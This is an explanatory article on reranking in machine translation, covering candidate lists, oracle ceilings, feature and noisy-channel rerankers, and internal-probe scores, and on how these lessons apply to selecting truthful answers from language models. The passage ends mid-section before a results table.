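# Reranking in Machine Translation and Its Lessons for Choosing Truthful Outputs

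## What is reranking, and how could it pick out truthful answers?

Reranking is a way to get better output from a text-producing model without changing the model. The model, or generator, writes several complete outputs for the same input. A reranker then scores these candidates and returns one of them. Machine translation researchers have studied the method since the early 2000s, and it is now routine. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, note that nearly all the top systems in recent rounds of WMT, a set of shared translation tasks, used reranking either to produce output or to build training data.

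A newer use of reranking is to select truthful answers. A large language model often answers a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If some score, perhaps one computed from the model's internal workings, could distinguish the truthful answers, a reranker could return them. Two decades of translation research on when such selection works, and how it fails, can inform whether this approach could succeed.

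In symbols, the generator turns an input *x* into a candidate list *C*(*x*), the reranker gives each candidate *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the system returns

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y \in C(x)} r(x, y),$$

where "argmax" means the member of the list with the highest score. The generator now has only to get a good output onto the list, not to put it first. The score can draw on information that the generator lacked, or could not use while it was still halfway through a sentence. The price is computation, since the system writes and scores many outputs in order to keep one.

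### Filling the candidate list

A translation or language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. A decoding method turns those probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and yields a single output, which leaves a reranker nothing to choose from. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding, that it can also miss a highly probable sentence that begins with a less probable word. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at each step. The finished ones form an n-best list, the n highest-scoring outputs that the search found. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, usually with some adjustment. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, top-p or nucleus sampling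 draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and a temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution.

Beam search tends to fill the list with probable candidates that resemble one another, while sampling gives more varied ones. More variety doesn't always help. In the experiments of *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), rerankers that chose among unrestricted samples mostly did worse than ordinary beam search without a reranker, whereas nucleus samples and beam search outputs made useful lists. When answers are short, sampling can instead produce duplicates, which beam search avoids by construction. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per question from a small model on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and found that 30–50% of the shorter outputs repeated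 an earlier sample.

The probability a generator assigns to an output is only partial evidence of its quality, which is why the system does not rely on the generator's ranking alone. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search procedure that finds the output a neural translation model scores highest out of all possible outputs. For more than half the sentences in an English–German test set, that output was the empty string. Beam search had hidden this problem because it usually failed to find the top-scoring output, even with a beam of 100.

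### Judging translations, and a short history

Translation researchers have several automatic measures of quality. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and penalises output that is too short. It often misses a correct paraphrase. Learned metrics go beyond matching words. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained neural models on human judgements to predict quality from the source sentence, the candidate and a reference. Quality estimation predicts quality from the source and the candidate alone, so it can rerank translations of new text, for which no reference exists. A metric that needs a reference can still rerank candidates if the others serve as references, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the candidate most similar on average to the rest.

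Reranking began in parsing and speech recognition, according to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of methods for generating text. In statistical machine translation, a second pass over the list of candidate translations let researchers add features and decision rules that the main search did not use. These lists were long, and the research bibliography *Re-Ranking* records gains with as many as 10,000 candidates in a 2007 study by Hasan, Zens and Ney. Neural systems have mostly worked with tens or hundreds. *Quality-Aware Decoding* used up to 200, and Chen and colleagues used up to 512. With language models, the method is called best-of-N sampling, in which the system draws N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. In mathematics and programming, the score often comes from a verifier, a model trained to predict whether a solution is correct.

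### Coverage and selection accuracy

A reranker can go wrong in one way only, by passing over an acceptable output that was on the list. If the list held none, the failure belongs to the generator. Coverage is the share of inputs whose list contains at least one acceptable output. Selection accuracy is how often the reranker picks an acceptable output when the list contains one. Multiplying them gives the result of the whole system:

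$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection accuracy}.$$

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the same identity in terms of probabilities in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* They call it elementary accounting, useful for locating where an opportunity is lost. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct but Unselectable* that the identity holds exactly for any procedure that returns one of the candidates. It does not cover procedures that merge or rewrite candidates, because they can produce a right answer that was never on the list.

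In an invented example, a generator writes ten answers to each of 100 questions. For 70 questions at least one answer is right, and for 49 of those 70 the reranker picks a right one. Coverage is 70%, selection accuracy is 49/70, also 70%, and final accuracy is 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%. Of the 51 failures, 30 had no right answer on the list, and in the other 21 the reranker picked a wrong answer when a right one was available. A perfect reranker would raise final accuracy to 70% at most. Perfect coverage with the same selection accuracy would also give 70%, and adding ten points to either factor alone would give 56%.

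Improving either factor helps equally here only because the two start out equal. Otherwise, the same gain helps more on the weaker factor. With coverage at 90% and selection accuracy at 50%, for example, final accuracy is 45%. Raising coverage by ten points brings that to 50%, while raising selection accuracy by ten points brings it to 54%. But better selection cannot raise final accuracy above coverage. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) notes that a stronger verifier "can approach the ceiling, but only candidate generation can raise it".

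Ma and colleagues give an example in which a majority vote missed a correct answer that was among the candidates. A model produced eight candidates for a multiple-choice question whose correct option was J. Three candidates had the answer A, one had F, one had J, and three had no readable answer, so the vote returned A.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 responses to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions from three open models. The right answer appeared among the responses in 87.7% of cases and won the majority vote in 78.4%, which implies a selection accuracy of about 89%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the responses only 43% of the time, so no reranker could have fixed the other 57% of failures.

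A high selection accuracy can also overstate how much a reranker helps. *GRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions about tables of data, had a correct candidate available in 77.6% of its selection decisions and chose a correct one in 86.3% of those, so 66.9% of its final choices were correct. Random picking would have scored 62.9%, because most of the candidates were correct. Its selection accuracy would have been about 81% (62.9/77.6).

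The other comparison that matters is with a single answer and no reranker. Yang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-Next write three solutions to each of 60 mathematics problems and then choose one itself. The lists covered 38 problems and the model submitted 30 correct solutions. Answering once, it had got 31. (Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, solved 57 of the 60 in one attempt.)

Coverage and selection accuracy are also not independent. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) increased the number of samples per mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000 for a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but final accuracy under their best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Selection accuracy must therefore have fallen from about 49% to 42%. The newly covered problems were hard, with a few right answers among thousands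 of wrong ones.

### Scores from inside the model

An internal signal is a score computed from the generator's own probabilities, attention or hidden states. Attention is the set of weights with which the generator draws on earlier tokens, and hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The simplest internal signal is the probability of the whole answer. Another, P(True), is the probability that the generator outputs "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

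A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, in this setting to predict whether an answer is correct. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, read the hidden state *h* at the last token before the answer and compute

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b),$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on graded answers, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Put *p* in the place of *r*(*x*, *y*) and the probe becomes a reranker.

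*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of this kind with four sampled answers per question. On 32 lists of readable answers, each with both right and wrong ones, the probe picked a right answer 27 times, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. On another set of 39 lists, some with unreadable answers, the probe succeeded 34 times. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, succeeded 35 times on that set, so beating chance does not by itself show that the hidden states contributed anything.

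### True, honest and safe answers

Choosing "truthful" answers can mean choosing ones that are true, honest or safe. An answer is true if it matches the facts. For a language model, an answer is honest if it matches what the model represents as true, even if the model is wrong. An answer is safe if giving it to the user does no unacceptable harm.

Truth, honesty and safety do not always occur together in practice. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the model Qwen3-14B was asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The answer is Glasgow, but the model wrote York and stated a confidence of 85 out of 100. The probe gave York a score of 0.665, which suggests that the model's internal state favoured the wrong city. A reranker guided by that score would rank York above any candidate that scored lower. If the same model had produced "Glasgow" by luck, the answer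 would have been true without being honest. A correct recipe for a nerve agent can be true and honest but is unsafe. A refusal is safe, though it tells the user nothing.

Internal signals are appealing because what a model states can differ from what its hidden states encode. Across four sets of factual questions and two model families, Xi and colleagues found that the probe's calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and actual accuracy, was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. However, what a probe learns to predict depends on its training labels. Theirs was trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it predicts truth, as far as the hidden states allow. A probe for honesty would need labels for what the model represents as true, which an answer key doesn't supply, and a probe for safety would need judgements of harm. The choice of target also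 changes coverage. For example, a list with four confident falsehoods and one refusal contains no true answer, but it may well contain a safe one.

### Where the comparison with translation is weak

Translation quality is a matter of degree, so a reranker that returns the second-best candidate usually loses only a little quality. Coverage and selection accuracy suit factual questions better, because an answer to "which city?" is normally either right or wrong. For translation, the natural ceiling is the oracle score, which is the average quality that a perfect reranker would reach on the same lists. Coverage can be measured for translation only after deciding how good a translation must be to count as correct.

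A sentence also has many acceptable translations, and a translation model spreads its probability over them. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence. Even on text like the model's training data, these samples covered only 16.4% to 57.8% of its probability on average, depending on the language pair. Probability can be far more concentrated for short factual answers. For 22.7% of the trivia questions that Fadeeva and colleagues tested, ten beam search outputs held more than 84% of the probability. Because two good translations seldom match word for word, a translation reranker has to measure how similar they are. Samples of a short answer often match exactly, but they may match because the model makes the same mistake every time.

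The most serious difference between checking translations and checking answers is the evidence available. A quality estimation model can compare each candidate translation with the source sentence, which contains nearly everything the translation should convey. The question "Which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture?" doesn't contain the answer, Glasgow, so the checker needs another source for that fact. If the checker is a probe on the same model that produced the answer, it can use only what that model has already encoded. Translation results apply more readily to tasks that come with evidence, such as answering questions about a supplied passage or writing programs that can be run against tests, than to answering from memory.

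## How much does the candidate list limit the result?

A reranker cannot return a translation that is missing from its list, so the obvious way to improve the best possible result is to make the list longer. Hasan, Zens and Ney (2007) tried this in *Are Very Large N-best Lists Useful for SMT?* (SMT is statistical machine translation). Other groups had used lists of 1,000 to 10,000 candidates. Hasan, Zens and Ney used up to 100,000, a size that later work has rarely matched.

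### One hundred thousand candidates

Their system translated Chinese into English. For each sentence, its search produced a word graph, a compact network of partial translations, from which a shortest-path algorithm extracted complete candidates. Different ways of dividing a sentence into phrases can produce the same English words, so the researchers extracted many more paths than they needed, about 7.4 million for an average sentence, and discarded the duplicates.

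To estimate the oracle score, they took 878 development sentences, each with four human reference translations, and picked from every list the candidate that needed the fewest word edits to match a reference. The BLEU scores of those picks rose with the length of the list:

| Candidates per sentence | Oracle BLEU | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1 | – |
| 10 | 38.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 41.3 | 2.5 |
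| 1,000 | 43.3 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 44.4 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 45.3 | 0.9 |

The true ceiling is probably a little higher, because the candidate with the fewest edits does not always have the best BLEU score. Even so, the ceiling rises roughly with the logarithm of the list's length, as Och and colleagues found in 2004 on lists of up to 4,096 candidates. The first 10,000 candidates add 8.3 points, and the next 90,000 add less than one.

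The actual reranker fell far short of that ceiling. It combined the main system's own score with several large language models, a word-by-word translation model and a model of sentence length, and the researchers tuned the weights on the development sentences. With 10,000 candidates, it raised BLEU on those sentences from 36.1 to 37.7, about a fifth of the possible gain. Using 60,000 candidates, the most that fit in memory during tuning, added another 0.1. On 1,082 test sentences not used in tuning, the reranker improved on a baseline of 31.5 by only about 0.5 points. Much of the gain on the development sentences therefore seems to have come from fitting the weights to them.

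Hasan and colleagues then ran a short test to see whether the list or the reranker limited the result. They added the human reference translations to the lists and scored them like any other candidate. Fewer than a quarter of the references ranked first. For most sentences, the reranker would have ranked another candidate above a professional translation even if the search had found that translation. The test is slightly harsh because a candidate that outranks the reference may be just as good, but the gap between 37.7 and 44.4 suggests that many of the top-ranked candidates were worse.

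If the reranker was limiting the result, a better one should gain more from long lists. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 translations per sentence from language models of five sizes and used a learned quality estimation model to choose among them. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese segments on a scale from 0 to 100. For the smallest model, the average rating rose from 45.7 with one candidate to 62.2 with 1,024, and for the largest from 69.4 to 74.6. The annotators rated translations from only those two list sizes, so the ratings do not show where the gains level off. Scores on learned metrics were still rising at 1,024 candidates, while BLEU peaked at around 16 to 32.

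For English–Icelandic, by contrast, the models often drifted into irrelevant languages such as Chinese, and reranking sharply lowered BLEU for all but the largest model. The learned metrics kept rising because they did not penalize the mixed languages. When a generator can barely do the task, a long candidate list contains few good translations and many bad ones that the reranker can score too highly.

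### Why long lists contain little variety

The slow growth of the oracle score has a simple explanation in Huang (2008), in *Forest Reranking*. The paper concerns parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, but the argument carries over to translation. Suppose a sentence involves *k* independent choices with two options each, such as one of two words for a noun or one of two positions for an adverb. There are then 2<sup>*k*</sup> complete versions of the sentence. A list of *n* candidates can hold all of them only if

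$$2^k \le n, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k \le \log_2 n.$$

A list of 50 therefore covers five or six such choices, and a list of 100,000 covers 16. Each tenfold increase in list size adds about 3.3 choices. If every extra choice were worth about the same, the oracle score would rise linearly with the logarithm of *n*, which is close to what Hasan and colleagues measured over their first few steps.

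The formula is a rule of thumb, because real choices differ in importance and depend on one another. A list can also vary more than log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) choices by changing one at a time, but it then lacks most of the combinations, and the best translation usually needs several choices to be right together. A sentence with 20 two-way choices has more than a million versions, so a list of 100 holds fewer than one in ten thousand of them. Huang cites an earlier parsing system whose lists of about 30 candidates lacked the correct parse for 41% of sentences.

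Lattices and forests avoid the problem by storing the choices instead of the finished sentences. A lattice is a network, like the word graph above, in which each edge carries a word or phrase and each path from start to finish is one translation. Twenty two-way choices in a row need only 40 edges but produce over a million paths. A forest does the same for tree structures. In "I saw him with a mirror", the phrase "with a mirror" can describe the seeing or the man. Both parses contain the phrase, and a forest stores it once.

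On a standard collection of parsed newspaper text, Huang's forests took up an eighth of the space of 50-candidate lists and had a higher oracle score, 97.8 compared with 96.7. These scores measure agreement with a human-made parse, out of 100. Doubling the lists to 100 candidates raised their oracle score by only 0.5. The actual scores differed less. The parser scored 89.72 without reranking, 91.43 with 50 candidates reranked, 91.49 with 100, and 91.69 with the forest. With both the 50-candidate lists and the forests, the reranker achieved about 24% of the gain that the oracle score allowed, so the actual gain grew roughly in proportion to the possible gain.

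A reranker cannot score every candidate in full when a million are packed together. Huang's reranker instead scored partial trees from the bottom up and kept the best 15 at each point, so it could discard part of the best parse before scoring the whole tree. Exact packing is even harder with neural translation models, because their probability for each word depends on every word before it. Two paths that separate and meet again therefore cannot share scores for the words that follow.

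### Four ways to widen a list

With sampling, the simplest way to get more variety is to raise the temperature. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024), in *Don't Rank, Combine!*, counted the distinct four-word sequences in candidate lists for English–German translation. The count kept rising with temperature, but the quality of the reranked output peaked at temperatures between 0.4 and 0.6 and then fell. Sampling can also produce candidates so poor that even the reranked output is worse than that of ordinary beam search. When XGLM, a small language model, translated from Chinese to English, a random pick from five samples scored 33.7 on the learned metric BLEURT. Reranking raised the score to 55.0, but beam search without a reranker scored 58.7.

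Another option is to change the input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Understanding Generalization Barriers for Neural Machine Translation*, looked for single source words that spoiled the translation of a whole sentence. Replacing such a word and translating again gave more varied candidates than the top of the beam, and they suggest using these for reranking. But the edited sentence may no longer mean the same thing as the original.

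**Recombining candidates.** Vernikos and Popescu-Belis's own method, QE-fusion, builds new translations from pieces of the old ones. In their example, one candidate begins "Fire in French chemical plant", where "at" would be more idiomatic. Another has "at" but says that the fire was "cleared" instead of "extinguished". No candidate gets both right, and a reranker can only choose among the candidates. QE-fusion starts from the candidate that a quality estimation model scores highest and finds the places where the others differ from it. At each place in turn, it tries the alternatives, rescores the results and keeps the best few. Like a lattice, this gives access to many combinations without listing them all.

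When QE-fusion combined parts of five candidates from XGLM, more than half of the resulting translations did not appear among 200 samples from the same model. For lists of up to 25 candidates, it matched the BLEURT score of an oracle reranker that chose candidates by comparing them with the human reference. QE-fusion can score as well as the best candidate on a list without seeing a reference because its output need not be on the list. It took about five times as long as plain reranking with the same scoring model.

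In sequential sampling, the prompt includes the model's earlier translations and the instruction "Please translate again for a better version." *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with parallel sampling, where each translation is generated independently. The experiments covered translation from English into six languages with up to 30 candidates, and the same quality estimation model chose among them in both cases. The second sequential translation was almost never identical to the first, but in later rounds the model repeated its earlier translations more often than independent samples matched each other. Including only the first and latest translations in the prompt reduced the copying and improved the results. With 30 candidates from Qwen3-32B, this version scored 83.72 on COMET, against 83.47 for parallel sampling. On MetricX, an error score where lower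 is better, it scored 2.56 against 3.01.

Part of the gain comes from better candidates rather than more varied ones. A model writes from left to right, so on its first attempt it translates the opening without having seen the rest of its translation. On the second attempt, it can use the whole first translation. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by translating sentences in pairs. Sentences were initially translated worse when they came first in the pair than when they came second, but after one revision the quality was comparable in both positions.

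At 30 candidates, human annotators preferred the sequential translations for fluency and style but judged the parallel ones more accurate. The researchers suggest that the source sentence influences the translation less as the conversation grows. They also warn that readers have trouble detecting a translation that is fluent but unfaithful. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports better results from parallel than from sequential sampling on a set of 30 competition-mathematics problems.

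*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), from the same Amsterdam researchers as *Ladders in Chaos*, reports that choosing among good translations is difficult. The team's entry used eight sequential candidates per text. In a separate test, the team gave several scorers eight translations of the same text, each from a different system. Standard quality estimation models picked the translation that human experts had rated best in 11% to 18% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Language models that compared the translations two at a time did better, reaching at most 22% for Chinese and 37% for Russian.

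**Varying what matters.** The methods so far add variety of any kind. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, added it in one attribute only. Their test sentences mention a person by profession, and a pronoun elsewhere in the English sentence shows whether the translation should be masculine or feminine. Translation systems often ignore the pronoun and choose the stereotypical gender. The researchers took the system's best translation, built a small lattice of its gendered variants (in Spanish, *el médico* or *la médica*), and had the same system search within that lattice. A reranker then chose the candidate whose grammatical gender agreed with the pronoun. For English–German, the share of people with the right gender was as follows:

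| Candidate list | Top candidate, no reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4, ordinary beam search | 60.1% | 66.5% |
| 4, varied in gender | 59.1% | 77.9% |
| 20, ordinary beam search | 59.0% | 74.3% |
| 20, varied in gender | 59.0% | 84.2% |

With four candidates, variety alone gained nothing, reranking alone gained 6.4 points, and the two together gained 17.8. Reranking four varied candidates also beat reranking twenty ordinary ones, but not for Spanish, where the four varied candidates reached only 55.7% and the twenty ordinary ones reached 63.5%.

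In this table, the reranker received the correct gender and the relevant word from the test set's labels. When a language model inferred them from the English sentence instead, accuracy for the varied German lists was still 76.4% with four candidates and 81.8% with twenty. The task suits reranking unusually well because the source sentence contains the evidence and a simple rule can check each candidate against it. This kind of reranking also requires knowing in advance which attribute is likely to be wrong.

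### Does the limit tighten for longer texts?

Longer texts involve more choices, so a list of fixed size should cover a smaller share of the possible translations, and reranking should help less. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides a first test of this, using paragraphs and documents translated between English and Japanese. With 32 candidates, the best learned scorer improved BLEURT by 5.09 points on average, and the gains had not levelled off. On the longest documents, of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the improvement was 2.34 points.

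The decline fits the prediction, but its timing suggests another cause. Results held steady up to about 256 source tokens and then dropped quickly. Most of the scoring models, and BLEURT itself, read at most 512 tokens, and in some cases the source and the translation share that limit. Beyond that length, the scorers and BLEURT were working from incomplete texts. Results declined slightly less with a scorer that moved a window along the document, though BLEURT still truncated its input. The study had no human evaluation, which might have separated the two explanations. It does show that 32 complete candidates are enough to improve a document of several paragraphs, even though 32 candidates can cover every combination of only five two-way choices.

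In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) measured the effect of length more directly, using shorter texts. They drew 1,024 candidates for each of 960 English source texts, with four models and three target languages. For each text they recorded the total gain from reranking and the number of candidates needed to reach 95% of it. With quality estimation reranking, the number of words in the source had almost no correlation with the total gain (−0.04 to 0.11, depending on the model) and a weak positive correlation with the number of candidates needed (0.13 to 0.23). With minimum Bayes risk decoding, the correlation with the number of candidates was stronger (0.26 to 0.37).

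Longer sentences seem to need longer lists, as the log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) argument implies, but they do not gain less in the end. The evidence is indirect because both studies measured what a reranker achieved, not the oracle score. The model's uncertainty predicted the total gain much better than length did. Reranking helped more when the model spread its probability over many possible next words, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 under quality estimation and 0.57 to 0.69 under minimum Bayes risk decoding. The number of candidates needed also varied widely between texts. For one of the models, about 60% of texts had reached 95% of their gain by 128 candidates, while the rest were still improving.

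### Repeated sampling and coverage

With language models the equivalent of a very long list is repeated sampling, and the ceiling it raises is coverage. If one sample answers a given question correctly with probability θ, then at least one of *n* independent samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − θ)<sup>*n*</sup>. A question that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of coverage after 100 samples and near certainty after 1,000. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, average this over questions of different difficulty:

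$$\text{coverage}(n) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(1-\theta)^n\big].$$

The formula has to be applied to each question before averaging, because averaging the success rates first can overstate coverage. Suppose each sample from a model has a 50% chance of being correct on half of the questions and no chance on the other half. The average success rate is 25%, and putting that into the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten samples. Actual coverage is just under 50%, and more samples can't raise it above 50% because the model never answers the other half correctly.

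Coverage usually keeps rising slowly for a long time, because most question sets include many questions that the model rarely answers correctly. If the values of θ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of questions still uncovered shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−α</sup>, where a smaller α means more very hard questions. Brown and colleagues measured a rise in coverage in mathematics between 100 and 10,000 samples that corresponds to an α of about 0.5. At that rate, halving the number of uncovered questions takes four times as many samples. Brown and colleagues fitted a closely related curve to many models and tasks, and it often described well how coverage grew.

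Without an automatic checker, however, selection stopped improving after roughly 100 samples. A program with a test suite or a proof in a formal language can be checked automatically, so a single success among thousands of failures is useful. Most questions have no such checker. The samples then have to provide both the right answer and the evidence for it, and drawing more of them provides only the answer. Bay and Yearick point out that when the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples make a majority vote more likely to return it.

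*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that coverage alone does not guarantee good selection. The proof uses a task with *M* possible actions, where a hidden fact determines which one is useful. Drawing more samples makes the useful action more likely to appear, but a selector with no information about the hidden fact cannot reliably do better than chance, however many samples it sees. Similarly, a list of every UK city includes Glasgow, but it does not help anyone work out which of them was the first to be European City of Culture.

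Many real checkers are only partly reliable. A test suite can pass a faulty program, and a learned verifier can prefer a wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats this as a problem of allocating limited resources. Its approach is to measure the verifier's error rates first, then jointly choose how many samples to draw, how often to call the verifier and what minimum score to require.

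## What must a reranker know that the generator does not?

A reranker that scored candidates exactly as the generator does would always return the generator's first choice. To improve on that choice, a reranker needs information that the generator lacks or does not use. *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004) tried an unusually wide range of such information, from word-translation tables to full grammatical analyses.

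### Features and weights

The team took a strong Chinese–English system and reranked its 1,000 best candidates for each sentence. They described each candidate by features. A feature is a function *h<sub>m</sub>*(*x*, *y*) that gives the candidate a number, such as its length in words or its log probability under some model. The reranker multiplies every feature by a weight *λ<sub>m</sub>*, adds up the results and returns the candidate with the highest total:

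$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y \in C(x)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m h_m(x, y).$$

This is a log-linear model, so a feature doesn't have to be a true probability or account for the whole translation, and a team can add any tool that outputs a number.

The standard way to set the weights is to make the human translations in the training data as probable as possible. That does not guarantee the best BLEU score, so Och and colleagues searched directly for the weights that gave the highest BLEU on 993 development sentences. They then added one new feature at a time to the baseline and measured BLEU on 878 other sentences:

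| Feature added to the baseline | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6 |
| Word translation from English back to Chinese (IBM Model 1) | 32.5 |
| English parse tree to Chinese words, on sentence fragments | 32.0 |
| English parse tree to Chinese words, on whole sentences | 31.7 |
| Order of phrases (two models) | 31.9 and 32.0 |
| Tree fragments attached to aligned words (two models) | 31.7 and 31.9 |
| Order of Chinese parts of speech | 31.8 |
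| Chinese parse tree to English parse tree | 31.6 |
| Best combination | 32.9 |

With a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 points, only IBM Model 1 gave a clear improvement by itself. It was also one of the simplest models in the trial. It ignores word order and asks how well the English words account for the Chinese ones:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{\varepsilon}{(l+1)^{k}} \prod_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i=0}^{l} t(x_j \mid y_i),$$

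where *k* and *l* are the numbers of Chinese and English words, *t*(*x<sub>j</sub>*|*y<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability that the English word *y<sub>i</sub>* corresponds to the Chinese word *x<sub>j</sub>*, *y*<sub>0</sub> is an empty word, and *ε* is a constant. The product runs over the Chinese words. If a candidate leaves one of them untranslated, one factor becomes tiny and the whole score collapses.

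The baseline system often dropped content words, and this feature penalised that mistake. The same model run in the opposite direction, from Chinese to English, brought no improvement. Its score is a product over the English words, so it does not penalise an omitted Chinese word. Och and colleagues suggest that it also overlapped with a word-translation feature already in the baseline.

### Why the parser preferred bad English

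The grammatical features failed. Adding the probability that a parser assigns to a sentence seemed to make the results worse, although it had looked like a natural way to detect ungrammatical translations, which were common at the time. Och and colleagues found that the parser assigned the highest probability to the system's faulty first choices and the lowest to the human translations. The average log probabilities, where a number closer to zero means more probable, were −147.2 for the first choices, −148.5 for the candidates with the best BLEU scores, and −154.9 for the human translations.

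Machine output contains more common words and fewer unknown ones, which raises its probability whether or not it is grammatical. Dividing by the frequency of the words did not solve the problem. Taggers and parsers also treat their input as correct. One team's part-of-speech tagger labelled "achievements" as a verb in "China 14 open border cities achievements remarkable", because a verb usually appears in that position. The team's parser similarly found verb phrases where there were no verbs. The parser contained plenty of information about English grammar, but its score did not measure whether a sentence was grammatical.

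### How far from perfect?

The best combination gained 1.3 points over the baseline, less than a tenth of the 13.7 points gained by an oracle that chose from 1,024 candidates and scored 45.3. The oracle's gain may overstate what a reranker could achieve, because the oracle chose candidates by comparing them with the same four human translations used to score it. It could gain by matching a translator's particular wording, even where that wording was no better than the alternatives.

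Och and colleagues therefore computed a second, round-robin oracle, which chose candidates using one human translation and was scored against the other three. They repeated this for each of the four translations and averaged the results. Scored against three translations, the system's first choices reached 28.3 and the round-robin oracle 31.7, a gap of only 3.4 points. An oracle that had access to the translations used for scoring reached 40.0, well above the human translators' 35.8. A flawed system's lists are unlikely to have been full of better-than-human translations, so much of that 40.0 must come from chance agreement in wording.

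The round-robin figure is probably too low, because an oracle that relies on a single human translation can miss a good candidate that is phrased differently. The real ceiling lies between the two figures. A gain of 1.3 points is more than a third of the smaller gap, though this comparison is rough because scores against three translations and against four are on different scales. Hasan and colleagues also used the same human translations for choosing and for scoring, so their oracle scores need the same caution.

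Tuning the weights can also produce gains that do not carry over to new text. Och and colleagues suspected that their method overfitted when it had many features to weigh, adapting to accidents of the development sentences. The risk grows with the number of parameters. Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network of hundreds of millions of parameters, trained to predict how BLEU varies across a candidate list. They used pre-training and artificially enlarged training data to help it generalise. The network improved on beam search by up to 4 BLEU points, and combining it with rerankers based on translation probabilities helped further.

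### Scoring in reverse

The success of a crude reverse model has a theoretical explanation in Bayes' rule. The generator, which researchers in this area call the direct model, estimates *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of translation *y* given source *x*. Bayes' rule rewrites this as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

The source is the same for every candidate, so *p*(*x*) does not affect the ranking, and

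$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{y} p(y \mid x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y} \big[\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)\big].$$

Noisy-channel scoring treats the source as a garbled version of the translation. The channel model *p*(*x*|*y*) measures how well a candidate *y* predicts the source *x*, and the language model *p*(*y*) measures how likely the candidate is as text.

Reranking helps because the generator and the reranker make different mistakes. If both were perfect, they would rank candidates identically and reranking would gain nothing. The language model can also learn from untranslated text, which a direct model cannot naturally use.

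The direct model has a weakness known as explaining away. When the words it has already written make the next one easy to guess, the source has little influence. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example from a German–English system trained on medical text. The source sentence means that production in Turkey equals 1.3% of Chinese production. The system wrote that it "is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drugmakers use these cells widely, so the training data presumably made "hamster ovary" very easy to predict after "Chinese". A reverse model, which predicts the German source from the English output, should give the words for "Chinese production" a low probability.

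Rearranging Bayes' rule shows what the reverse direction contributes:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \log p(x).$$

The channel score is higher for candidates that are more probable given the source than without it, so a bland sentence that could translate almost anything scores badly.

### Two weak scores that work together

Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the method with neural models. They kept the direct model and added the other two:

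$$\frac{1}{t}\log p(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda}{s}\big(\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)\big),$$

where *t* is the length of the translation so far, *s* is the length of the source, and *λ* is a tuned weight. The divisions by length keep the scores comparable while a translation is still growing. For reranking complete candidates, the researchers left them out. The language model for English had learned from 193 million sentences of news. BLEU scores for German–English, on the sentences used for tuning, were:

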